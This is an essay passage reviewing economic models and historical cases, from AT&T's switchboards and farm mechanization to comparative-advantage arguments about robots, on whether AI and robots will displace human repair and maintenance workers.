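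Similar turning points appear in models of the whole economy. When Korinek and Suh hold the amounts of labor and machinery fixed and let machines take over more tasks, nearly all of the early gain goes to workers. Total wages then peak and fall, although output keeps rising. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income collapses if the share of tasks that need people shrinks faster than technology and the rest of the economy raise the value of the remaining work.

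### When it pays to give a machine the wrong task

So far, each task has gone to whoever does it at lower cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm may give AI a step that a person does better. The paper models work as an ordered sequence of steps, each of which a person or machine must complete. AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result.

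Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, a person has to check the draft. If AI also finds and analyzes the data, the person still makes only one check, which takes no longer. A longer chain of AI steps is more likely to go wrong, but it removes the handovers between those steps.

Suppose a job has three steps. A person can do the middle one in eight minutes, while checking AI's work takes ten minutes per attempt, so the middle step considered alone should go to the person. AI does the first and last steps, succeeds at each 95% of the time, and tries again after a failure. With a person in the middle, AI's two steps are checked separately, which takes 21 minutes on average, and the manual step brings the total to 29. If AI does all three steps and is equally reliable at each, they can be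 checked together at the end, which takes about 12 minutes on average. Even if AI failed at the middle step three times in five, having it do all three would still be quicker.

The last human task between two automated ones interrupts the machines, and a firm may accept worse work from a machine to avoid the interruption. This weakens the protection workers get from being a bottleneck. For the same reason, better AI can have little effect for a while and then cause a sudden reorganization once it can reliably handle a longer chain of tasks.

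Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in existing work. They combined people's ratings of what AI can do with records of the tasks users give Anthropic's models. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, separately, from a language model's ordering of occupational tasks. The steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. AI was more likely to do a particular kind of step when it also did the neighboring ones. It did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through a workflow, even when their overall share was the same.

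These are correlations from work done largely on computers, where a failed attempt usually wastes only time. A robot that cross-threads a bolt early in a repair may damage the part, and a final check may not reveal the damage. Chaining should therefore be weaker in physical repair, except for steps that a robot can safely undo and repeat.

### How long could weak links last?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the weakest-link idea to the whole US economy. As in the model by Farboodi and colleagues, firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set *σ*, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's, at 0.3. At that value every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

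If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

[1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 1%. Cognitive work as a whole is an estimated third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely good would raise output by less than 20%.

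Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model to the period since 1950. In private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept to the tasks they did in 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate when firms automated them. Its answers put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These answers are a fragile basis for the results, because if automation was actually half as fast, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

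They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the model has reached its limits, but the date, which falls between Cotra's forecast and Lee's, shows roughly when the last human tasks stop holding the economy back.

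Both futures also have a version in which people keep 3% of the tasks forever. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Machines become so plentiful that their share of income shrinks to zero, and workers receive all income. If machines can eventually do every task, rising wages make it worthwhile to automate even the last one, and all income goes to the owners of machines. Jones and Tonetti suggest that rewiring a renovated building will remain human work for at least several decades, and much of the repair of old infrastructure is similar. In the slow future, growth is nearly the same for 75 years whether or not people keep the last 3% of tasks permanently, so it would be almost impossible to tell from growth figures which case is true.

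Critics think the simulations' assumptions make automation slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to an earlier draft, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks. It also points out that the model takes its parameters from decades before recent AI, has no separate feedback from AI to AI research, and includes no digital workers who could multiply while the human workforce grows slowly.

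In a later draft, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding to that draft, expects at least 30% by then. The blogger argues that a low *σ* stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need people, and predicts robots with the general working ability of a typical human around 2030. The evidence for this prediction is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and early demonstrations of dexterous robots.

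The objection about research is the strongest of these, because inventors would look for profit in human tasks that are scarce and expensive. The forecast for 2030 depends much more on whether physical skills follow the same path as cognitive ones than on this objection. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He also says weak links may bring risks forward even as they delay benefits, since damage to one link can be very costly.

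### Ninety years at the switchboard

The American telephone company AT&T took most of a century to remove a human bottleneck, even though it knew about the problem and had a machine that could solve it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the history. Telephone operators connected calls by plugging in cables by hand. A mechanical switch that could do this existed by March 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators on Santa Catalina Island, California, on June 4, 1978.

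Manual switching worked well in small networks, but the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A hundred thousand subscribers can form about five billion pairs. As the big-city exchanges grew, service got worse and AT&T needed more and more operators. By the 1920s the company was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce. As the O-ring argument suggests, the operators' importance gave AT&T a reason to replace them.

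Several common explanations don't account for AT&T's delay in adopting automatic switches. The company had capital, skilled managers and enormous scale, and it made its own equipment. In the 1900s it already knew the limits of manual switches and was testing automatic ones. Regulation, if anything, encouraged it to invest in machinery, because it could use the investment to justify higher rates. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain the delay.

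Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to interdependence. AT&T had built its services, equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer relations around operators, so a machine that only connected calls did not fit. The company had to adapt the switch and the rest of its business to each other. Washing machines, by contrast, could take over laundry with few other changes.

After 1919 the main obstacle to automatic switching was cost. It saved the most in large, complicated exchanges and much less in the small ones that served many Americans. It spread as the equipment improved and local networks grew, largely as the break-even rule predicts. A witness at congressional hearings in 1940 expected complete mechanization within a few years, but it took 38 years.

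Some repair work is less connected to the rest of the operation than switching was. With a system like HardwareDx, a robot that could do the technician's manual work might need few changes elsewhere. But replacing a technician like the one at Hillsboro, who had to deal with doors, generators, breakers and outside suppliers, would mean changing much more of the site.

Lee's median of 50 years seems unremarkable next to the 59 years between Norfolk and Catalina, but Feigenbaum and Gross chose a case of unusual delay. They note that hybrid corn and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors could adopt them without reorganizing their work. AI could also do much of the redesign that AT&T's engineers had to do. And cities had automatic exchanges long before Catalina did. AI systems could likewise stop depending on people before the most remote substation lost its repair crew, if enough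 automated sites in every essential industry could keep one another running.

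## Does comparative advantage guarantee people a place in repair work?

Even if robots became better than people at every part of repair work, firms might still employ people to do it. A robot can't do other work while it is making a repair, and that other work may be worth more. David Ricardo applied this reasoning to trade between countries in 1817, and some writers now use it to argue that people could keep their jobs however good AI becomes.

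The opportunity cost of a task is what a worker or machine gives up producing by doing that task instead of another. Whichever has the lower opportunity cost has a comparative advantage in the task, even if the other does it faster.

### A robot that is faster at both jobs

Suppose a robot can do 20 inspections or 4 repairs in an hour, and a person can do 1 of either. The robot is faster at both, but it gives up five inspections for every repair it does, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have the comparative advantage in repair, and robots have it in inspection.

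A site might have 10 robot-hours and 8 human-hours a day and need 8 repairs. If robots do the repairs, which takes them two hours, they can do 160 inspections in the other eight and people can do 8, for a total of 168. If people do the repairs instead, the robots can spend all 10 hours on inspections and complete 200, which is 32 more.

How much the firm will pay these people depends on the price of robots. If a robot rents for $100 an hour and does four repairs in that time, each repair costs $25, so no firm will pay more than $25 an hour to a person who does one repair an hour. If the robot rents for $8, the most a firm will pay is $2. People's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases, but an hour of their work is worth at most a quarter of a robot-hour, so the limit on their pay falls with the robot's rent.

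The wage can also be lower than this ceiling. A person who isn't needed for repairs can inspect, which is worth a twentieth of the robot's rent, or $5 when the rent is $100. If the site needs more repairs than people can do, robots do the rest and people earn the full $25. If people can do all the repairs with time to spare, some of them inspect and competition lowers the wage to $5. At a rent of $8, the wage is between 40 cents and $2.

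Better robots lower the limit on a person's pay, just as cheaper ones do. At a rent of $100 an hour, a robot that did 10 repairs an hour would limit a person's pay to $10 an hour. A robot that did 20 would be twenty times as fast as a person at both jobs, so nobody would have a comparative advantage in either, and an hour of human work would be worth $5 at both.

### Would robots stay expensive?

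People in this example earn a decent wage only if robots rent for far more than $8. Noah Smith, who writes an economics newsletter, has argued that AI could stay expensive to use even when it is cheap to run. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may one day outdo people at every task but argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even then.

AI runs on computing power, or compute, which is limited at any given moment. Smith gives an example in which a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that job. Some readers objected that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith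 answers that a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable things for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using AI keeps rising.

The example works only if nobody can add more compute at a reasonable price. If a firm could add the same amount again for $500, AI could do both jobs. A patient who paid that $500 would still be $500 better off, which is more than they would gain from a human doctor who worked for free.

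Smith accepts that his argument needs a limit of this kind, and that the limit must apply only to AI. A general shortage of energy would not help, because people need energy too and AI's owners might outbid them for it. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said plentiful jobs were possible, not certain. He also recommended laws to stop data centers from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

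It is harder to say whether such a limit would last. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Newman asked why anyone who cared only about output would feed, clothe and house inefficient workers when the same land, materials and electricity could go into making more AI. Smith pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, of an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed. They concluded that people should have plenty of work if either nature or law limits the resources that can go into AI, though Newman doubts that nature will.

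Robots raise the same problem. A robot that costs $8 an hour to build and run can rent for $100 an hour only while factories can't make enough of them. That $92 margin is a strong reason to build more factories. High rents can protect people's jobs until supply catches up. Lee puts the time between a capable humanoid and a large fleet at 10 to 20 years, which would be a long time for a technician. But high rents can't protect those jobs permanently unless something else limits robot production.

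A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib argues that the physics of chips sets such a limit. Gates on today's chips are 48 nanometers apart, and the smallest possible gate would be 0.34 nanometers long, from which the article concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip grows with the square of that ratio. Firms can also make more chips. The article's other point, that cheaper compute creates more demand for it, is sounder, but we can't infer from it how high the price will stay.

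A shortage of compute would protect repair workers only if automating repair took a lot of compute. In Smith's example, a doctor keeps her job because an AI doctor would tie up compute worth $2,000 elsewhere. A repair robot may need much less compute than an AI engineer, and a shortage of motors and grippers may limit its use more. If so, a legal cap on data centers would do little to protect technicians' jobs.

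### What happened to working horses

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok, another economics blogger, also used comparative advantage to defend the value of human work. Many readers responded by asking about horses. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, but engines replaced them anyway.

Horses had survived earlier technologies very well, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the railway had reduced that to one. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker told farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. Most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor in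 1940, but by 1960 the number of horses in the country had fallen 85% from its peak.

An example in the same essay shows why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plow one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse should plow. Each acre it plows lets the tractor haul ten more ton-miles. But if the profit on those ten ton-miles is less than the daily cost of keeping the horse, the farmer makes more money without it.

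Horses did become cheaper to feed, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In a discussion below the essay, its author suggests that other costs mattered more, because tractors did not reduce the cost of shelter, veterinary care or the farmer's own time. Smith similarly thinks horses were replaced because the city land used for their stables and the human time spent looking after them became more valuable in other uses.

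Employing people on a repair site costs more than their wages. Somebody has to train, supervise and insure them, and the operator of a remote site may have to house them. Suppose this comes to $5 for every hour of work. When robots rent for $100, the most a firm will pay a person falls from $25 to $20. When robots rent for $20, the firm will pay nothing, and when they rent for $8, it would lose $3 an hour even on an unpaid worker. A firm may therefore turn down free labor even though everyone still has a comparative advantage in something.

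Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that people differ from horses in ways that should protect them. The first, he argues, is that people are harder to substitute. Engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were about a hundred times better at all of a horse's jobs. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, at others, so more AI makes people more useful at the tasks where its lead is smallest. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other.

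This is true, but it doesn't guarantee people a place. In the example, the tractor is ten times as good as the horse at hauling and only five times as good at plowing, so the horse is also an imperfect substitute, and the farmer may still get rid of it. Tabarrok himself accepts that people could produce more and earn less if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises. He says he would worry if robotics made great progress while AI's intelligence stagnated, because machines would then be good at the same things as people. Progress in robotics might hurt repair workers even if AI's intelligence also improved. If a robot's rent stays constant while its output rises from 4 repairs an hour to 20, the most a repair worker can earn falls by four-fifths.

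Tabarrok's point about tools is stronger. Unlike horses, which can't drive tractors, people can use new technology to produce more. If better equipment and advice from AI let a technician do three repairs an hour, the ceiling on his pay triples, to $75 at the high rent and $6 at the low one, less the cost of the equipment. His pay still depends on the price of robots, so if that price falls, his tools have to improve fast enough to make up for it.

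The discussion below the horse essay includes a rough model of this race by the essay's author. In the model, investors can buy either equipment for people to use or machines that work without people. Under the usual assumption that capital earns a third of income, wages hold steady only if technology for people improves at least a third as fast as technology for full automation. If full automation improved by 10% a year and technology for people by 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year. The model leaves out any task that only people can do, so it assumes that machines can already do the whole job.

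Tabarrok also argues that people will own the AI and spend their gains on things other people make. That spending may help waiters and musicians, but it does much less for technicians, since few customers care whether a person or a machine replaced a circuit breaker.

### Wages too low to live on

In his Epoch AI article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are his personal guesses. He explains them with a standard model of production but doesn't calculate them from it.

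In the model, output is

*Y* = *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor and *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads. A worker's wage is the extra output from adding one more worker, which is

*aAL*^(*a*−1) *K*^*b*.

If AI can do everything a worker can, adding AI is like adding workers. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor's exponent *a* is 0.6, capital's exponent *b* is 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is for land, which stays fixed. A tenfold increase in the workforce with no new capital would cut wages by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would fall by only 21%, because only land would be in short supply. Technology would then have to improve by 26% to restore the original wage.

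Barnett thinks technology could keep ahead of this for many years, because AI would also speed up research. But he expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which seems impossible. After that slowdown, more AI means lower wages. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the survivors would become scarce enough to earn more. If AI can replace those workers, the lower limit is the cost of running AI, and people's comparative advantage doesn't raise it.

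Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett points out that people could live on investments, government payments or charity, and he is broadly optimistic about their welfare. But a person with enough money to live on has little reason to clear a flooded cable tunnel for $2 an hour, so it is doubtful that firms could count on cheap repair workers.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Ricardo's trading partners, unlike horses, can refuse to trade. Both countries must gain, or one will go back to making everything for itself. People can turn down a job, but to support themselves without trading they need land, energy and materials, which they may not be able to afford if AI's owners also want them.

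### All bottlenecks automated, with people still at work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what happens if AI can do all kinds of work and compute keeps growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*.

For each kind of work, *L* is the human labor spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. People and compute are therefore perfect substitutes within each kind of work, at a rate that differs from task to task. Total output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, which may be strong complements.

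Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without its price rising beyond some limit. He suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He lists energy production, logistics and the maintenance of productive infrastructure among the likely bottlenecks.

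He proves that compute eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose people did all repairs and AI did everything else. A fixed number of people could do only a fixed number of repairs, while the number of factories and power stations kept growing. The price of a repair would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do it. Firms would then gain by moving some compute into repair.

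Ricardo's theory allows for AI doing work in which people have the comparative advantage, because it doesn't require both sides to specialize completely. When a small country trades with a large one, the small country may make only wine and still not make enough for both. The large country then makes wine as well as cloth, and its costs determine the price of wine.

Suppose the robots from the first example are available alongside 1,000 people, who can do 1,000 repairs an hour between them. When firms need 800 repairs an hour, people do them all and spend the remaining time on inspection. When firms need 5,000, people do 1,000 and robots do the other 4,000, which takes 1,000 robot-hours. People now do a fifth of the repairs instead of all of them, but nobody has had to leave, and repair is still their best job. If robots still rented for $100 an hour, each person's hourly pay would rise from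 $5 to $25.

Restrepo uses "automation" to mean that compute does some of the work, though people may keep doing it too. His proof therefore gives no reason to think that firms will expel people from maintenance, only that machines able to do it will exist and be in use. AI systems may then no longer need the people who still work beside them.

People in the model earn the most by doing whatever saves the most compute. If machines also do that work, the wage for a skill is

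*W* = *A* × CEU,

where *A* is now the value of a unit of compute, and CEU, for compute-equivalent units, is the amount of compute that an hour of this labor saves at its most compute-intensive task. In the robot example, an hour of repair saves a quarter of a robot-hour and an hour of inspection saves a twentieth. People therefore do repairs and earn a quarter of the rent, as before. Those who do supplementary work that firms leave entirely to people earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, or else firms would use the compute.

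This also means people stay in repair only if no other work they can do saves more compute. If a technician could retrain as a nurse and save half a robot-hour there, he would earn $50 instead of $25. Robots would then do his repairs, even though he was still willing and able to do them.

The model partly supports Smith. In its basic version, the value of compute falls as compute accumulates but settles at a positive level, so wages don't fall to zero. Smith suggests wages might rise forever, but in this version they don't. If AI also does scientific research, technical progress raises the value of each unit of compute, and wages rise with it. In both versions, income from compute grows faster than wages, so labor's share of all income shrinks to zero.

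How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, AI takes on each worker's least compute-intensive tasks first, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to make a machine do repairs, technicians can earn far more than $25 because no robot competes with them. Their pay then drops to $25 as soon as a suitable robot arrives. Repair is more likely to follow this second path if AI continues to advance faster than robotics.

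### How well the model fits repair

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, although his proof only needs it to become large enough. Using an estimate from 2023, he puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and he puts the human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the computing power of all the world's computers. Compute would have to double 13 times to match them, or 23 times at the higher figure. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, so growth could continue long past that point.

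The supply of robots is a more serious difficulty for repair. To cover physical work, Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy, which leaves out the robots' bodies. A firm can switch compute in seconds from writing software to planning repairs, but it can't turn a server into a robot arm. Compute could therefore be abundant while robots were scarce, and people would then keep doing most repairs until factories had built enough robots.

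He also assumes that every task, including every physical one, can be done with a finite amount of compute. The model can't test this assumption about technology. If a single bottleneck repair remained impossible for machines, it would hold back the whole economy, as the permanently human tasks do in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the pay of the people who could do it would rise without limit. Lee mostly accepts the assumption but disagrees about the timing, which Restrepo's long-run results leave open.

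The model also uses the same cost *α* however rarely a task comes up, so it has no break-even point and underestimates the cost of automating rare repairs. That cost is still finite, so it delays automation of a true bottleneck but does not prevent it.

But a rare repair may not be a bottleneck. Although maintenance as a whole must expand as firms build more power stations and factories, repairs to forty-year-old valves need not, because the number of those valves isn't growing. The price of these repairs can't rise forever either, since at some point the owner would replace the valve. By Restrepo's definition they are supplementary work, which firms may leave to people for as long as the old equipment lasts. This is a good argument for Lee's position, and it applies to a large part of today's grid, though not to the new plant that a growing AI industry would build.

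Fixed resources mainly affect what people earn. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, although particular trades could. If the group as a whole earned less, some workers could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce more than they were earning outside it. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone needs scarce land or energy, because people there would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help by expanding the supply of both, but Barnett thinks this expansion must eventually stop.

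If land accounts for a tenth of output and its supply never grows, the value of compute halves each time compute grows a thousandfold, instead of settling at a positive level, unless technology makes up the difference. The most that people can earn halves too. Robots would still move into repair, but people might leave it. In the robot example, a technician who won't work for less than $10 an hour, and who costs the site another $5 to supervise and house, is worth hiring only while robots rent for more than $60.

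## Has cheap labor held back machines before, and could AI make labor cheap again?

A firm choosing between a robot and a technician compares the cost of each, and both costs can fall. If technicians' pay fell along with the cost of renting robots, firms might keep employing people for much longer than one would expect from robot prices alone. AI could lower technicians' pay by displacing office workers, some of whom would move into the trades.

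The idea that cheap labor delays machines is old. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American firms mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because they were short of workers. Robert Allen, another economic historian, has used the same reasoning to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

### The price of a spinning jenny

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, made his case with the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves invented it in Lancashire in the 1760s. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. Buying a jenny made sense only if labor was expensive compared with capital.

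Allen measured the yearly cost of capital as

*r* = *P*(*i* + *d*),

where *P* is the purchase price of capital goods, *i* is the interest rate and *d* is depreciation, which he put at 5% a year. He then divided wages by this cost and set the result for England in 1600 at 1. In the eighteenth century the ratio reached 1.9 in England, against 0.8 in France. Allen concluded that a jenny paid for itself in Britain but not in France or India, so only in Britain was it worth anyone's while to spend years perfecting one.

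The wages in this ratio are those of building laborers, and historians disagree about how much they earned. Stephenson (2017), in *‘Real’ wages?*, re-examined the London building sites that the standard figures come from. Contractors often stood between the institutions that kept the records and the men who did the work, so the recorded rates may overstate what laborers took home. In the Economic History Society's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, Stephenson shows that if pay was 25% lower than historians had thought, London falls from the highest wages in Europe to the lower end of northwestern Europe's advanced economies. Allen (2018), in *Real wages once more*, replied that the evidence for such a large overstatement is unpersuasive.

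Even if Stephenson is right, Allen's ratio of wages to capital prices changes less than wages do. Allen calculated the price of capital goods from wages and building materials in equal parts, so lower wages also reduce that price. Cutting the English wage by a quarter lowers the English ratio by 13%, to about 1.65, which is still twice the French figure.

A more damaging objection concerns spinners' wages, since the jenny replaced spinners and not bricklayers. Humphries and Schneider assembled the first long series of British hand spinners' wages. They found that spinning was badly paid work for women and children, and that pay did not rise much before the jenny arrived. They defend this work in *Wages at the wheel*. Allen disputes their findings, and adds that the wages of handloom weavers relative to the cost of machinery drove the later development of the power loom.

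Allen's own sources suggest a smaller gap for spinners than for laborers. In the late 1780s, the traveler Arthur Young reported that an English spinner earned 6¼ pence a day and a French one the equivalent of 4½. A 70-shilling jenny cost 134 days' pay for the English spinner and would have cost 187 days' pay for the French one. Other economists object that Allen assumes a household with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in fewer hours. They calculate that if the spinner worked as long as before and sold more yarn, the jenny would have been profitable in France too.

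The jenny is therefore weak evidence that high wages drive mechanization. England and France differed in many ways besides wages, and a better test would compare places that were alike until some suddenly lost their cheap workers.

### When farms lost their workers

Economic theory allows for more than one result in such a test. Cheap labor should discourage technology that replaces workers, but it could encourage technology that makes them more productive. A tomato harvester lets a farmer grow the same crop with fewer people, so it is worth more when workers are scarce. A better fertilizer raises what each worker produces, so it is worth more when there are many workers. Repair technology includes both kinds. A robot that replaces a technician is like the harvester, while software that helps a technician find faults faster is more like the fertilizer.

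American farms provided a test in the 1960s. Under the bracero program, which began in 1942, farmers hired Mexican workers on seasonal contracts, almost half a million a year at its height. The US government ended the program on December 31, 1964, hoping to raise wages and employment among American farm workers.

For *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2017), Clemens, Lewis and Postel searched government archives to find out how many braceros had worked in each state. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labor in six states: Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas. They compared what happened there with what happened in states that had few braceros or none.

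In a state where braceros had been 30% of the seasonal workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers could not change their equipment, methods or crops, and by about 3% if they could only add equipment. The data rule out both predictions. Wages in the most affected states rose no faster than elsewhere, and American workers did not take more of the jobs.

Farmers turned to machines where they could. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could pick, but few farmers had bought them. California's growers adopted them rapidly as soon as the braceros left. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, which the change hardly affected. Clemens and colleagues had harvester figures for only one crop in these two states, but the timing is hard to explain without the loss of the braceros.

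Most other bracero crops had no comparable machine. Growers in the affected states cut their output of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers, and it stayed lower relative to other states. A utility that ran short of technicians before suitable robots existed could similarly leave some equipment unmaintained or retire it early.

The loss of workers also affected what people invented. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing technology from 1948 to 1985 and matched 2,563 of them to 16 crops. The share of work done by foreign seasonal workers in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. After the program ended, patents rose 3.3% for each extra percentage point in a crop's share. A typical difference between crops, about 16 points, meant 71% more patents, or nearly three a year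 on top of an average of four.

Patenting of technology for the least exposed crops hardly changed, so inventors don't seem to have just switched from those crops to the others. The effect reached its full size within three or four years and lasted at least 15. It was strongest for the tasks that used the most labor. Sixteen crops is a small sample, but San got similar or larger estimates when using the distance from Mexico to where each crop was grown to predict its exposure.

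More patents did not guarantee a working machine. Output of lettuce, the crop most dependent on foreign workers, still fell. The new technology also did not fully compensate farmers. In the states that had taken part in the program, farm values fell further in the counties that lost more workers. Farm owners had been better off with cheap labor, as Lee believes the owners of mines and chip fabs will be.

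### A delay of years or decades

These studies show that farms bought machines sooner when they lost cheap workers. They do not show that farms would never have bought machines if the workers had stayed, and the history of cotton suggests that they eventually would have. Clemens and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that machines harvested 8% of American upland cotton in 1950 and 78% in 1964. Nearly all of that change came while farmers could still hire braceros. States with more braceros tended to mechanize more slowly, but they did mechanize.

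In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White landowners in the region depended on black laborers and sharecroppers, whom they paid little and tried to keep from leaving through law, violence and promises of protection. After the flood, many of these workers lived for a time in relief camps that the landowners controlled, where guards beat people who tried to leave. Many workers then left the region for good.

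*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded counties with similar dry ones in the same state. Between 1920 and 1930, the black share of the population fell by 14% in the flooded counties relative to the others, and it had not recovered by 1970. White workers moved in, so the total population changed little, but they probably cost more to employ.

The value of farm machinery in the flooded counties had recovered by 1930 and was well above that in the other counties by 1940. The flooded counties had about 0.04 more tractors per farm in 1940, 0.17 more in 1954 and 0.62 more in 1970. Farmers first replaced the mules they had lost, which suggests that they didn't mechanize simply because the flood forced them to replace old equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu found no comparable change after 1927 in counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood. The figures for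 later decades are less certain because so much else was happening in the South by then.

The dry counties mechanized too, between about 1940 and 1970. Cheap labor had delayed machines there by a decade or more. The delay depended partly on keeping workers from leaving, and landowners tried hard to prolong it, even getting the Red Cross to return workers to their plantations. The value of their land did not jump when the farms mechanized.

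Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* examines how much low wages delay mechanization when workers are free to leave, using a model of American farming from 1910 to 1960. Farmers in the model choose each year between tractors and horses, based on the prices of both, the wage and the quality of the tractors on sale. Horses needed more labor, so low wages favored them. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread fastest.

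Manuelli and Seshadri then ran the model with wages fixed at their 1910 level, which left farmers with about 30% fewer tractors by the late 1950s than in the main version. When they instead fixed tractor quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall was severe in every decade. By their index, tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. This is a simulation, but it suggests that half a century of stagnant wages would have slowed the spread of tractors without stopping it, and that improvements in the machine mattered a great deal.

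The longest delay was in fruit and vegetables. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* reports that until fairly recently American farms had a ready supply of immigrant workers and little reason to invest in labor-saving machines. Output of these crops grew through the late twentieth century while wages stayed fairly steady. Of the farm cases, this one comes closest to cheap labor permanently stopping mechanization. But soft fruit is also hard for machines to pick, so cheap labor doesn't fully explain the delay.

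None of these cases shows cheap labor holding off a good machine forever. But low wages can keep people in repair jobs for years or decades longer while the machines are still mediocre. Delays that long could fit within Lee's median forecast of 50 years, but would be much harder to reconcile with Cotra's forecast of ten.

### The return of the hand car wash

In Britain, workers have even replaced machines that firms had already installed. Garages and petrol stations had bought mechanical car washes, but drivers began to queue for workers with hoses and buckets instead. The Conversation's *The return of the hand car wash and the UK's productivity puzzle* reports that hand washes have about half of the commercial market, while expensive machines stand idle.

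*Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* examines 46 hand car washes in two cities between 2014 and 2017 and counts 36 of them as cases of labor displacing technology. That count is too high, because 20 of the 36 stood on the sites of closed petrol stations. Supermarkets had been driving such stations out of business by selling cheaper fuel, so their mechanical car washes would have disappeared regardless of what car washers earned. The stronger evidence comes from ten hand washes that operated alongside mechanical ones at open petrol stations, and three more in alleys next to open stations.

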